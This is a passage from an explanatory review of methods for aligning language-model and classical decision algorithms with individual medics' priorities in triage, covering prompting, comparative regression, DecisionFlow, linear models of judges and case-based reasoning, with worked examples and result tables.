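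Suppose option A is the high-fairness choice and the model tends to pick it under either prompt, five times out of five under the high-fairness prompt and three times out of five under the low-fairness one. If the target is low fairness, a majority vote gives A, by three votes to two. Subtracting the high-fairness votes gives A a score of 3 − 5 = −2 and B a score of 2 − 0 = 2, so the algorithm picks B. The subtraction removes the model's general bias toward A and leaves only the effect of the prompt.

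The results fit this account. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the label, first for high targets and then for low ones. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of adjustable values.

| Model | Baseline | Target in the prompt | Prompt and weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 60.6 / 39.4 | 58.3 / 38.6 | 46.5 / 48.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.5 / 45.5 | 73.0 / 64.2 | 80.5 / 84.9 |
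| Llama 2 7B | 54.9 / 45.1 | 68.9 / 54.8 | 75.0 / 75.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.4 / 50.6 | 79.6 / 76.1 | 83.0 / 86.4 |

The two baseline figures add up to 100 because every choice that doesn't match the high target matches the low one. For Llama 2 13B, five votes under the target prompt alone did no better than a single answer (79.5% and 75.8%), so the whole gain came from the opposite prompt. The model produces each sample separately and never receives the others, so the arithmetic explains the gain better than Hu and colleagues' suggestion that the negative samples may help the model understand the wrong answer.

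The method didn't work on Falcon, possibly because that model handles such instructions differently. The averages give all six attributes equal weight, so the three scenarios on protocol focus count as much as the 21 on utilitarianism.

Weighted voting has a drawback that doesn't show up in this dataset. When there are two options, changing the target from high to low reverses every sign, so the two targets always get opposite answers unless there is a tie. That suits scenarios in which one option is labeled high and the other low. In the field, however, one casualty may be so badly hurt that medics at both ends of the scale would treat that person first, and the vote could still pick a different patient for each medic.

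The written reasons are also less informative than they look. In one scenario, a medic has six casualties and an inexperienced assistant. They can treat all six together, which gives everyone a moderate chance of survival, or the medic can treat three alone and leave the other three to the assistant, which gives those three a low chance. Hu and colleagues label splitting up as the risk-averse choice. This makes sense if risk means how much the number of survivors might vary. If, for illustration, everyone had a 50% chance under the first plan, and the medic's patients had a 90% chance and the assistant's 10% under the second, both plans would save three people on average, but the standard deviation would be about 1.2 survivors under the first and 0.7 under the second.

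Llama 2 13B, set to high risk aversion, picked the split, but the main reason in its explanation was that treating everybody together would probably lower the overall survival rate, which concerns the average, not the spread. A medic who read this explanation would learn little about how the algorithm handles risk. The software also picks the explanation at random from the runs that reached the winning option, so it doesn't describe the vote.

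Kitware's *ALIGN* software lets a user swap the model, the target or the whole method by changing one setting, then compare two versions side by side. Its developers retested the 62 scenarios on newer models, without the vote. Describing the target raised average accuracy from about 50% to 75.0% for a newer Mistral 7B, 65.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, 75.3% for Qwen 2.5 32B and 74.1% for Llama 3.3 70B. The 70B Llama did no better than the 7B Mistral, although Hu and colleagues had seen an improvement from 7 to 13 billion parameters and thought that larger models might be easier to align.

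The best results in that test, 80.7% and 82.6%, came from two versions of Kaleido, a model other researchers built to judge whether an action supports or opposes a given value. Kaleido rates each option against the attribute instead of choosing between the options. It still did no better than chance on fairness.

*ALIGN* also tested prompting outside triage, on public opinion surveys, with targets such as "college graduate" or "lives in the South". The gains were small, from 0.2 to 6.8 percentage points depending on the model. A demographic group is a much vaguer target than a decision-making tendency, since college graduates often disagree with one another.

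### Scoring the options and choosing by arithmetic

A prompt that describes a high or low target is a poor fit for a medic in the middle of the scale. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, allow any target between 0 and 1 and take it out of the prompt altogether. Their method, few-shot comparative regression, has four steps:

1. The software looks through a set of scenarios that people have already scored and finds five whose wording resembles the new case. Between them, the five must cover every level of the attribute's scale.
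2. The model receives the definition of one attribute, the five examples and the new case. It writes its reasoning and then scores how strongly each option expresses the attribute. It scores all the options together so that it can compare them.
3. The software repeats this for every other attribute. It can also take five sets of scores and average them.
4. An ordinary formula measures how far each option's scores lie from the person's target, and the software picks the nearest option.

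The formula is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. If option $o$ has the score $s_k(o)$ on attribute $k$ and the person's target is $t_k$, the distance is

$$d(o)=\sqrt{\sum_k\bigl(s_k(o)-t_k\bigr)^2}$$

Suppose the attributes are merit focus and affiliation focus, and the model scores option A (0.9, 0.5) and option B (0.3, 0.7). One medic, who cares little about blame and a lot about comrades, has a target of (0.2, 0.8). Another medic's target is (0.9, 0.4).

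| Target | Distance to A | Distance to B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.76 | 0.14 | B |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.10 | 0.67 | A |

The model didn't need to know either target to produce the scores. If a third medic takes over, the software only has to repeat the subtraction and squaring, which takes practically no time. In fact, the four scores settle the choice for every possible medic. With $m$ for the merit target and $a$ for the affiliation target, A is nearer whenever

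$$3m-a>1.2$$

and B is nearer when the left side is below 1.2. Merit counts three times as much as affiliation here because the options differ by 0.6 on merit and only 0.2 on affiliation. In another case the ratio would be different.

One of the paper's two benchmarks has six attributes with seven levels each, which makes 117,649 possible targets. Adams and colleagues could test their own method on all of them, but they tried the prompt-based method on only 60 sampled targets plus the two extremes, because each new target meant running the model again. The stored scores are useful only while the case stays the same. If a casualty starts to bleed more heavily, for example, the model has to score the options again.

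The distance rule can distinguish moderate people from extreme ones only if some of the options have intermediate scores. Suppose a medic's target for merit focus is 0.6 and every case offers one option that scores 0 and another that scores 1. The option at 1 is nearer, so the algorithm always chooses it, as it would for a medic whose target is 1.0. Its average choice is then 1, and the gap score from the programme's triage tests is only 0.6.

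Scoring also gives a clinician something specific to correct. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool that displays the criteria and rules behind a model's scores, and illustrates it with simulated patient records from a mass-casualty exercise. In the example, a clinician finds a patient with a score of 4 who should have a 3, records the correction, and can then track how far the model's scores are from the corrected ones. These scores describe patients' condition, not a medic's attributes, but the same kind of check could catch an incorrect merit score for an option before it affected a decision.

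### How much better is comparative regression?

*Steerable Pluralism* uses two benchmarks, neither of which concerns triage. The Moral Integrity Corpus contains questions people posted online and chatbot replies, which annotators linked to moral values such as care, loyalty and authority. HelpSteer2 contains chatbot replies rated for qualities such as correctness and length. In both benchmarks, the correct reply is the one whose human labels are closest to the target, so the test doesn't require decisions from a real person.

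With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, comparative regression was right on 58.9% of the moral questions, against 54.8% for the prompt-based method, and on 68.4% of HelpSteer2, against 57.2%. Untuned models did about as well as random choice when averaged over all targets. Comparative regression's lead was smaller on the moral questions, which are closer to triage, and both methods got more than 40% of them wrong. Adding solved examples to the prompt-based method didn't help, so comparative regression's advantage seems to come from scoring the options and not just from having examples. Kaleido, which performed best on the triage scenarios in *ALIGN*, was only slightly better than chance here, so the ranking of methods evidently depends on the material.

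Adams and colleagues also applied comparative regression to the programme's battlefield scenarios, targeting one attribute at a time. In their probe about a wounded comrade and a wounded enemy, the baseline algorithm chooses to treat the enemy, and its output cites the order to be neutral. With a target of 90 out of 100 for ingroup bias, the tuned algorithm scores the comrade at 100 and the enemy at 0, close to the human labels, and chooses to treat the comrade. Across four attributes, tuning improved the average alignment score by 31%, although it didn't help on every target. Examples made the model's scores more accurate, which improved alignment.

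The triage test compares the tuned algorithm with a baseline, which is easier to beat than a model that has the target in its prompt. The evidence that comparative regression beats prompting therefore comes from online questions and chatbot replies, not from triage.

### Several attributes at once

Real medics have several attributes, and a single case may involve more than one. In *Steerable Pluralism*, prompting became less accurate as the target included more attributes, and on HelpSteer2 its accuracy fell to chance when all five were present. Comparative regression also lost accuracy but stayed above chance throughout.

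Conflicts between attributes are also a problem for the arithmetic. Suppose a target asks for the maximum on both fairness and moral desert, and one option scores (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). Both are exactly 1 away from the target, so a tiny error in the model's scores would decide who gets treated first. The software could at least report such a near-tie to the medic, whereas a model prompted with contradictory instructions just gives an answer. Adams and colleagues propose giving the attributes different weights in future work. This would break the tie if researchers also measured which attribute matters more to the person, separately from where the person stands on each.

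It is also important to know which attributes a case involves. If both casualties are strangers, affiliation should make no difference, and it wouldn't if the model gave both options the same affiliation score. But the model has to score affiliation anyway, and the two scores may differ. Suppose the medic's target is (0.6, 0.9) for merit and affiliation, and the model scores the options (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.6). Their distances from the target are 0.61 and 0.50, so the second option is chosen. On merit alone, the first option is much nearer, at 0.1 against 0.4, so the meaningless affiliation scores have changed the decision.

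Kitware has therefore added a prediction of each attribute's relevance to its regression algorithms. A natural way to use such a prediction is to multiply each squared difference by a relevance weight $r_k$ between 0 and 1:

$$d(o)=\sqrt{\sum_k r_k\bigl(s_k(o)-t_k\bigr)^2}$$

With a weight of 0 for affiliation, the first option correctly wins. But the prediction can also be wrong. If the model missed a line saying that one stranger belonged to the medic's regiment, it would discard the attribute that mattered most to this medic.

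The programme's later tests suggest that tuning to several attributes can work. McVay and colleagues report that tuned algorithms matched their targets significantly better than baseline algorithms on each of the four attributes they tested individually: merit focus, affiliation focus, personal safety, and search or stay. Tuned algorithms also did better on several artificial targets that combined two attributes, such as affiliation with merit or affiliation with search or stay, and on four-attribute targets taken from the profiles of real participants. The advantage held when the researchers changed the underlying language model, for instance from Mistral to DeepSeek.

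The results for targets from real participants are the most important of these. Artificial targets can be easy because a researcher may pick extreme or convenient combinations, while a real profile often has middling values that are harder for an algorithm to match. A statistically significant improvement over the baseline is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure how often the tuned algorithm would make the same choice as the medic it was tuned to. Whether people trust such algorithms more is a matter for separate experiments.

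### Structuring the decision before choosing

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, object that language models tend to pick an answer first and justify it afterwards. In their method the model begins with a table. It lists the options and the facts that might matter, such as the severity of an injury or a patient's rank, and notes how each fact bears on each option. It then gives every entry a weight in the light of the target and drops the entries whose weight is too low. In the triage tests the cut-off was 0.3. Next, it turns the entries into numbers and adds them up:

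$$U(i)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,r_{ij}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the value of fact $j$ for option $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is its weight. The model picks the option with the highest total and writes an explanation naming the facts that mattered most.

In an invented example, two patients have injuries with severities of 0.8 and 0.6 and ranks with values of 0.2 and 1.0. If the target is high fairness, the model might give severity a weight of 0.9 and rank a weight of 0.1. It drops rank, and the first patient scores higher, 0.72 to 0.54. If the target is low fairness, the weights might be 0.5 and 0.8, and the second patient scores higher, 1.10 to 0.56. Because the weights depend on the target, the model has to run again whenever the target changes, unlike in comparative regression.

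Chen and colleagues tested DecisionFlow on a larger version of the triage alignment dataset. They considered the original 62 scenarios too few and reported frequent alignment errors in them, so they revised the scenarios and expanded the set to 200 human-checked cases. Those errors are a reason for caution about the earlier accuracy figures, since a wrong label can make a correct choice count as an error. With GPT-4o, DecisionFlow averaged 79.25% (90.5% for high targets and 68.0% for low ones), compared with 69.25% for the best competing method. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, its lead was only 0.4 points.

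However, Chen and colleagues compared DecisionFlow with a plain majority vote over three answers. They left out the votes under the opposite prompt, which had produced the entire gain from voting in Hu and colleagues' experiment and had helped most with low targets, where DecisionFlow also has its largest lead. The comparison shows that DecisionFlow's structure beats ordinary prompting, but not whether it beats the weighted vote.

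DecisionFlow made its most striking gains outside triage, on problems about which fruit to grow and which shares to buy. Those problems have a right answer, the most profitable choice, so they test how well a model reasons, not whether it can follow a person's priorities. The table gives the main results. Its rows use different tests and models, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

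| Work | Test material | Triage? | Comparison | Tuned or structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, best model | 62 scenarios | Yes | Baseline, 50% | 84.7% (mean of high and low) |
| *ALIGN*, prompting | The same 62 scenarios | Yes | Baseline, 49–50% | 66–75% |
| Adams and colleagues, 70B model | Moral questions | No | Prompting, 54.8% | 58.9% |
| Adams and colleagues, 70B model | Ratings of chatbot replies | No | Prompting, 57.2% | 68.4% |
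| Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o | 200 scenarios | Yes | Majority vote, 69.3% | 79.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o | Choice of crop | No | Best competitor, 56.7% | 76.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o | Choice of shares | No | Best competitor, 34.2% | 64.7% |

Chen and colleagues also divided the work between models to find the weakest step. When the small Qwen 2.5 7B did everything, average accuracy on triage was 68.4%. When it only gathered the facts and GPT-4o did the weighing and choosing, accuracy rose to 76.5%. Having GPT-4o gather the facts as well added less than three points. By these numbers, most of the improvement came from better weighing, although the researchers stress information gathering.

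A review of 80 cases by human annotators, half of them triage, supports this. The annotators found the most mistakes at the stage where the model assigns weights and drops facts, but there were mistakes at other stages too. In one case about a motorway pile-up, the model correctly calculated totals of 1.26 for one strategy and 1.17 for the other, then chose the second. Comparative regression can't make this mistake, because ordinary software does the final comparison.

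### The model's own leanings

Tuning has to overcome a model's existing tendencies. In Chen and colleagues' tests, untuned GPT-4o chose the option with the high label in 85.5% of the triage scenarios, Qwen 2.5 14B in 82%, and Qwen 2.5 7B in 61%. Most of the older models in Hu and colleagues' experiment were closer to an even split. When a simple prompt gave GPT-4o low targets, its choices matched them only 22% of the time.

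This is probably a side effect of training models to be agreeable to most people, since high fairness and high regard for the total benefit sound more admirable than low fairness. Adams and colleagues found the same leaning in their untuned models, and a stronger one in reward models, which developers train to predict the replies people will prefer. Comparative regression was about equally accurate at both ends of the scale, because a model can rate an option as unfair without having to recommend it.

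Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't remove its leaning. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models and 25 American physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. The physicians were divided, and in 24 cases neither option got more than 70% of their votes. But each model, asked ten times, usually gave the same answer at least nine times. The models differed from one another. The weight on the patient's autonomy was 6% to 13% for four of them, including GPT 5.2 and Grok 4, against about 44% for the physicians as a group. These weights depend on how the researchers labelled the options, and some rankings changed when other physicians relabelled them. The models' consistency doesn't depend on the labels, and it helps explain why taking a majority vote over repeated runs of one prompt adds so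 little.

A model can also discuss a person's values without acting on them much. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested four families of models on medical cases in which patients expressed preferences. The models acknowledged those preferences in every trial, but the aggressiveness of the treatments they recommended changed only modestly. When the prompt required the models to list the patient's values before reasoning, their recommendations became less sensitive to those values. An explanation that mentions the right attribute is therefore weak evidence that the tuning has worked, and researchers have to check the model's actual choices.

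### Giving examples instead of a description

A clinician who can't easily describe their priorities could give the model some past choices instead. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), Kohane, a physician and researcher at Harvard, tested this with his own decisions. For each of 200 pairs of patients, he chose who should get the one free appointment the next day, and he compared his choices with those of three models, each run three times. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

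Without examples, the models' agreement with Kohane's decisions (kappa) was 0.17 for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.23 for Gemini Advanced. When Kohane put 100 of his other decisions in the prompt, GPT-4o rose to 0.26, but Gemini fell to 0.14 and Claude to 0.05. The runs varied a lot, so the exact order of the models means little. But none of them came close to his judgement with the examples, and two seemed to get worse.

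The models did better on an easier task, in which Kohane sorted patients into three groups by seriousness and always put the more serious group first. Claude followed this order perfectly without any examples, and GPT-4o's agreement with it rose from 0.60 to 0.83 after 81 example comparisons. But this order is close to ordinary medical sense. When Kohane added his own rule that patients with eye pain always come first, Claude's agreement was 0.31 both before and after the examples, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.25 to 0.17. The models did well when his preference resembled what they would have done anyway, but tuning matters most for unusual preferences.

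Kohane sums up such tests in an Alignment Compliance Index:

$$\text{ACI}=(C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}})+\lambda\,(P_{\text{after}}-P_{\text{before}})$$

$C$ is the model's agreement with the clinician, $P$ is its agreement with itself from one run to the next, and $\lambda$ is the weight on $P$, which Kohane set to 1. For GPT-4o with the 100 examples, the index is 0.09 + 0.33 = 0.42. Weighting the two equally can mislead, although consistency is valuable. GPT-4o had the highest index in the study, 1.07, when it was instructed to decide by the years of healthy life that an appointment would save. Its agreement with Kohane fell by 0.08, while its agreement with itself rose by 1.14. The model had become perfectly consistent, but its kappa with Kohane was 0.09, so its choices matched his hardly more often than chance would. $C$ should therefore be checked separately when tuning an algorithm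 to a person.

These models are now two years old. Kohane put all his examples into one long prompt, but other systems use a person's decisions differently, by searching a store of past cases for the most similar ones.

### Steering the models of 2026

Newer models follow stated priorities much better, at least when the priority is a single number. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, studied a different kind of triage, the decision whether to send a patient to an emergency department. Their target is a cost ratio $r$, which expresses how many times worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone unnecessarily. For a given ratio, it makes sense to send the patient whenever the probability of an emergency is above

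$$p^*=\frac{1}{1+r}$$

The threshold is about 9% with a ratio of 10 and about 91% with a ratio of one tenth, so two clinicians with different ratios can agree about a patient's chances and still decide differently.

The researchers asked each model for the probability of an emergency in one query and for a decision in another. They used the two sets of answers, on 1,248 versions of the cases, to work out which cost ratio best explained the model's decisions. They did this first with no stated priority and then with seven ratios stated in plain language, from 1:100 to 100:1.

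Without instructions, the implied ratios varied widely between models, and even within the same model depending on how long it had to reason. With instructions, GPT-5.4 and the DeepSeek V4 models followed the requested ratio closely over most of the range, although DeepSeek needed its reasoning mode to do so. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning hardly changed. A few months earlier, Chandak and colleagues had described steering clinical values as an open question with discouraging evidence. The new results are more encouraging, but a cost ratio is simpler than a profile of four attributes, and few people would object to a more cautious model, so getting a model to favour one's comrades is a harder test.

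Yamin and colleagues also describe an alternative that leaves the priority out of the prompt. A hospital chooses a cost ratio and uses a modest number of cases its clinicians have reviewed to find the probability threshold that gives the lowest total cost for a particular model. Ordinary software then compares the model's probability for each new patient with that threshold. As in comparative regression, the model makes the estimates and arithmetic applies the priority.

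Most of the models gave inaccurate probabilities, but they were good at ranking patients by risk, and a threshold based on reviewed cases needs only the ranking. If a model always gives 40% when the true risk is 15%, the hospital can adjust the threshold to account for the error. This correction fails if the relation between the model's estimates and the true risk changes, so the hospital would need to recheck it periodically and whenever it switched models.

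## How can an algorithm learn from a person's earlier decisions?

Comparative regression and the adjusted threshold both require someone to first express a priority in numbers. A medic may find that hard but has usually made many decisions already, and an algorithm can learn from the record of those instead. It can fit an equation to the decisions, or store them and look up the ones most similar to the new case. Psychologists developed the equation approach more than fifty years ago.

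### Equations that replace the judge

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, describes the method. A judge rates a series of cases, each described by the same numerical cues, such as test scores. A linear regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the ratings:

$$\hat y=b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+\dots+b_Kx_K$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_K$ are the cues, $b_1$ to $b_K$ are their weights, $b_0$ is a constant, and $\hat y$ is the predicted rating. The equation then rates new cases in the judge's place. The regression uses only the judge's ratings, so it works even when nobody knows how the cases turned out.

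Goldberg tried this on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. The patients already had a diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could check both the psychologists and their equations against it. Of the 29 equations, 25 were slightly more accurate than the psychologists they modeled. The psychologists' ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28 on average, and the equations' at 0.31.

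A copy can beat its original because people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on two days, while the equation always gives the same answer. Goldberg also worked out when this advantage is large enough to matter. Let $r_m$ be the equation's correlation with the diagnoses and $r_j$ the judge's. Then

$$r_m=G R_e$$

$$r_j=G R_e R_s+C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

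$R_e$ measures how well the best possible linear equation predicts the diagnoses, and $R_s$ measures how well the judge's equation predicts the judge's decisions. $G$ is the correlation between the two equations' predictions. $C$ is the correlation between their errors, so it is above zero if the judge notices something real that a weighted sum misses.

For the typical psychologist, $G$ was 0.68 and $R_e$ was 0.46, and their product gives the equation's accuracy of 0.31. Multiplying this by $R_s$, which was 0.77, lowers the first part of the judge's accuracy to 0.24. $C$ was only 0.08 and adds back about 0.05. So the psychologists saw something that their equations missed, but they gained less accuracy from it than they lost by applying their own weights inconsistently.

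The advantage shrank but didn't disappear when Goldberg fitted the equations to fewer cases. Equations built from 86 patients were more accurate than the psychologists they modeled in 72% of comparisons on the remaining patients. At the hospital where the psychologists had been most accurate, equations built from just 33 patients were still more accurate in 62% of comparisons.

Averaging ratings across people also removes inconsistency. The mean rating of all 29 psychologists correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, better than the typical equation, and an equation fitted to that mean did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging is a good way to get an accurate diagnosis, but it doesn't help a medic who wants an algorithm that follows their own priorities.

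### Does the equation capture the person?

Psychologists came to call this method "bootstrapping". In 1979, Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* reported five comparisons between judges and their equations. On average, the equations predicted better than the judges in all five. Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, also ran a test that changes how to interpret this result. They put all the cues on a common scale, kept the direction of each cue's weight, and drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each task. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows the average correlation with the true outcome.

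| Task | Judges | Equations fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Artificial values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

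Random weights did about as well as weights learned from the judges, and equal weights did better every time. The judges had made an important contribution by identifying which cues to use and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. But the equations' success is almost no evidence that they had captured what was distinctive about each judge.

The one published exception that Dawes knew of concerned 43 bank loan officers, who had to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms and their equations about 72%. Goldberg later rescaled the financial ratios, many of which had very lopsided distributions, and fitted the equations again. After that, 72% of the equations were more accurate than their officers. The officers' decisions hadn't changed, so the result depended on how the researchers scaled the ratios.

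Weights matter so little in these tasks because good signs tend to go together. In Dawes's example, one person scores cases by $X+2Y$ and another by $2X+Y$. If $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.80, although the two people have opposite priorities. More generally, if $X$ and $Y$ are on a common scale and their correlation is $r$, the scores correlate at

$$\frac{4+5r}{5+4r}$$

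In difficult triage decisions, the patient who does better on one count usually does worse on another, so $r$ is negative. At $r=-0.5$ the correlation between the two people's scores falls to 0.5, and at $r=-0.8$ it is zero. Equal weights are therefore a poor substitute for a medic's own weights in the cases where medics disagree, so an algorithm has to estimate each medic's weights well.

Dawes's rule of thumb is that a regression needs 15 to 20 observations for each cue before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. A regression on the 11 scales of the personality questionnaire would therefore need 165 to 220 patients. The rule comes from predicting outcomes, and fewer patients might be enough for a very consistent medic. But the six or twelve probes that Cohn and colleagues collected would support a regression on one cue at most.

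Difficult decisions also have no equivalent of the diagnosis that Goldberg used to check accuracy. An equation therefore can't be shown to be more accurate than the medic, only to apply the medic's own policy more consistently. The natural test is to give the medic new cases and see whether the equation predicts the answers.

### Learning from choices between two patients

Medics in triage pick one patient over another rather than rating each on an eleven-step scale, and participants in research on kidney allocation do the same. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020) used a website called "Who Gets the Kidney?" to learn a separate decision function for each participant from such choices. The researchers used a few simple patient features and built the pairs so that each choice would show which feature the participant cared about most.

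A common way to fit such a function is logistic regression. It gives each feature $k$ a weight $w_k$ and treats the probability of choosing patient A over patient B as

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_k w_k(a_k-b_k)}}$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the two patients' values on that feature. Suppose that a person's past choices give a weight of 0.8 to every ten years of life gained and 0.5 to every dependent child. Patient A would gain twenty years and has no children, and patient B would gain ten years and has two. The sum is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so the probability of choosing A is about 45%. An algorithm that always takes the likelier option would choose B, but the figure also shows that this is close to a toss-up for this person, and the software could flag it.

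Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, keeps more of the uncertainty by learning a distribution over people's preference functions. Her method draws from this distribution to set the patients' weights while the software matches donors to patients. This satisfied a varied group better than one fixed set of weights did. The method is meant for a community, however, and a person handing over a single decision would probably not want the algorithm to use a stranger's priorities. It could work for one person if the distribution described the researchers' remaining uncertainty about that person's weights.

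A fitted function also depends on when the person made the choices. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* fitted separate models to the same participants' choices in different sessions and found that the models' predictions differed significantly. If a person changed their mind halfway through, weights fitted to all the sessions together describe neither the old view nor the new one.

An equation that predicts someone's choices well may not describe how they think. The psychologist Paul Hoffman called equations fitted to people's judgements "paramorphic", meaning that they simulate a judgement without implying that the person computes a weighted average. Interviews can reveal reasoning that the choices don't show. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewers first asked which features of a patient should and should not count, then went through further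 features one by one. They also took two features that the participant considered relevant, made up two patients who each had the advantage on one of them and were otherwise identical, and asked the participant to choose between them and explain why.

This could make the fitted model more faithful and reduce the number of choices needed to fit it. If a regression gives a patient's rank no weight, the medic may have ignored rank on principle, or the record may contain too few cases in which it mattered. Asking the medic directly settles which explanation is right. And if an interview reduces eight possible features to three, Dawes's rule requires 45 to 60 choices instead of 120 to 160. This approach also has people do what Dawes thought they were good at, choosing and coding the information, and leaves the weighing to arithmetic. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193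 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity didn't predict how long the patients survived, but the individual features they had recorded did.

### Looking up similar cases

Case-based reasoning does without an equation for the person. It solves a new problem by finding similar old ones and adapting what was done then. Molineaux, Weber and colleagues, in *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage*, built such a system in DARPA's programme, with datasets and attribute-scoring functions from BBN and Soar Technology and a triage simulation from CACI. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* rebuilds it for another domain and sets out the steps:

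1. For every past scenario with a known decision, the software lists all the decisions that were possible and analyses them.
2. It stores the scenario, the decision, the analysis and the attribute value that the decision expresses as one case.
3. It learns how heavily each feature should count when it compares two cases.
4. In a new scenario, it again lists and analyses the possible decisions, and finds the stored cases most similar to each one.
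5. It takes a weighted average of those cases' attribute values and picks the decision whose average is closest to the person's target.

Suppose the attribute is affiliation focus and the target is 0.8. For the decision to treat a comrade first, the three nearest cases have values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their average is 0.81. For the decision to treat a stranger first, the values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the average with the same weights is 0.29. The software chooses to treat the comrade first because 0.81 is closer to the target.

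The system learns from past decisions, which can come from many people, but it still needs a target profile. Cohn and colleagues describe an index that covers both the medical features of a case and the profile of the decision-maker. One example attribute is resolve. A high-resolve profile would favour cases in which someone followed a plan through, and a low-resolve profile would favour cases in which someone switched plans as conditions changed. A purer version would store only one medic's decisions and repeat what that medic did in the nearest cases. It would need no target profile, but the medic would need to have seen a great many casualties.

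The analysis in the first step matters because cases that look alike can develop differently. Rauch, Addison and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios*, describe three tools for it. One runs many simulations, each of which picks actions, fills in facts that the medic can't observe, and generates the resulting states. The software then examines the possible futures by how likely and how good they are. Another tool stores past events as networks of probabilities and uses them to infer missing facts about the current situation, such as an injury that nobody has seen yet. The third applies quick rules of thumb like those people use under pressure.

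The results of this analysis become part of the case, so the software can compare consequences as well as wounds. A chest injury and a severed artery share few symptoms, but if the simulation predicts that both patients will die in about ten minutes without treatment, a decision about one may be a good precedent for the other. If the simulation is wrong about how fast patients get worse, the software will choose the wrong precedents.

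*Classical AI vs. LLMs* reports that the original system improved alignment in simulated military triage, and gives detailed figures for its own version, which chooses health insurance plans. The researchers stored 5,000 cases and tested the system on 1,000 others, each with four plans to choose from. The targets were three invented people with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1. The case-based system matched the target's choice 89.2% of the time. GPT-4 also matched it 89.2% of the time and GPT-5 89.5%, both using Hu and colleagues' weighted vote and no past cases.

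With the vote, the language models were nearly perfect for the two extreme people but worse for the moderate one, for whom the case-based system did better. The researchers found it hard to describe moderate risk tolerance in words without borrowing from the descriptions of the extremes, whereas a case-based system can take any number as its target.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because no real person made the choices that the systems had to match. The researchers placed four combinations of high and low risk tolerance and high and low desire for choice at 0.01, 0.34, 0.67 and 1.0 on a single scale, and trained a neural network to give every plan a value for risk tolerance. The middle of the scale therefore seems to mix two attributes, which makes the result for the moderate person hard to interpret. The choices also came from a formula, so they lack the inconsistency that makes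 real people hard to match.

Sen, Weber and colleagues (2025) observe in *Decision-Maker Alignment* that datasets for matching algorithms to individual decision-makers are small because they are difficult and expensive to create. They propose extending existing datasets, which can add many scenarios but no more real decisions by the medic whom the algorithm is supposed to match.

### Slips and habits

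A record of decisions includes mistakes. The medic in the earlier example gives his usual answer 90% of the time. An algorithm that copies his decision in the single most similar past case will sometimes copy a mistake, so it will match his next decision only 82% of the time, which is how often his own decisions in two such cases match. If it follows the majority of three such cases, it will match him 88% of the time. A rule fitted to a long record will come close to the maximum of 90%.

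Looking up more cases therefore does some of the averaging that a regression does. But the tenth most similar case is less similar than the first, so at some point the software starts to average over decisions about different problems. A regression with no term for age has a related weakness. If the medic deliberately makes an exception for children, the regression will average out the exception as if it were another slip, whereas the stored cases would preserve it.

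Neither method removes a mistake that the person makes every time. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, an equation fitted to their decisions will also give that information the wrong weight. For example, if a medic always overestimates how long young soldiers can wait, the algorithm will repeat that error, and more consistently than the medic did.

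A check against professional standards could catch some of these errors. Rauch and Molineaux, in *Role-Based Ethics for Decision-Maker Alignment*, compare an algorithm's triage decisions with the military's guidelines for treating combat casualties. Experts sometimes have good reason to depart from the guidelines, so the framework accepts a departure if similar past decisions support it. The check therefore depends heavily on the quality of those past decisions, because a mistake left in the record could lead the framework to accept a similar one.

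### What each method needs

| Method | Data | In an unfamiliar case | What a medic can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on one person's ratings | About 15–20 cases per cue, by Dawes's rule | Extends the same weights | One weight per cue |
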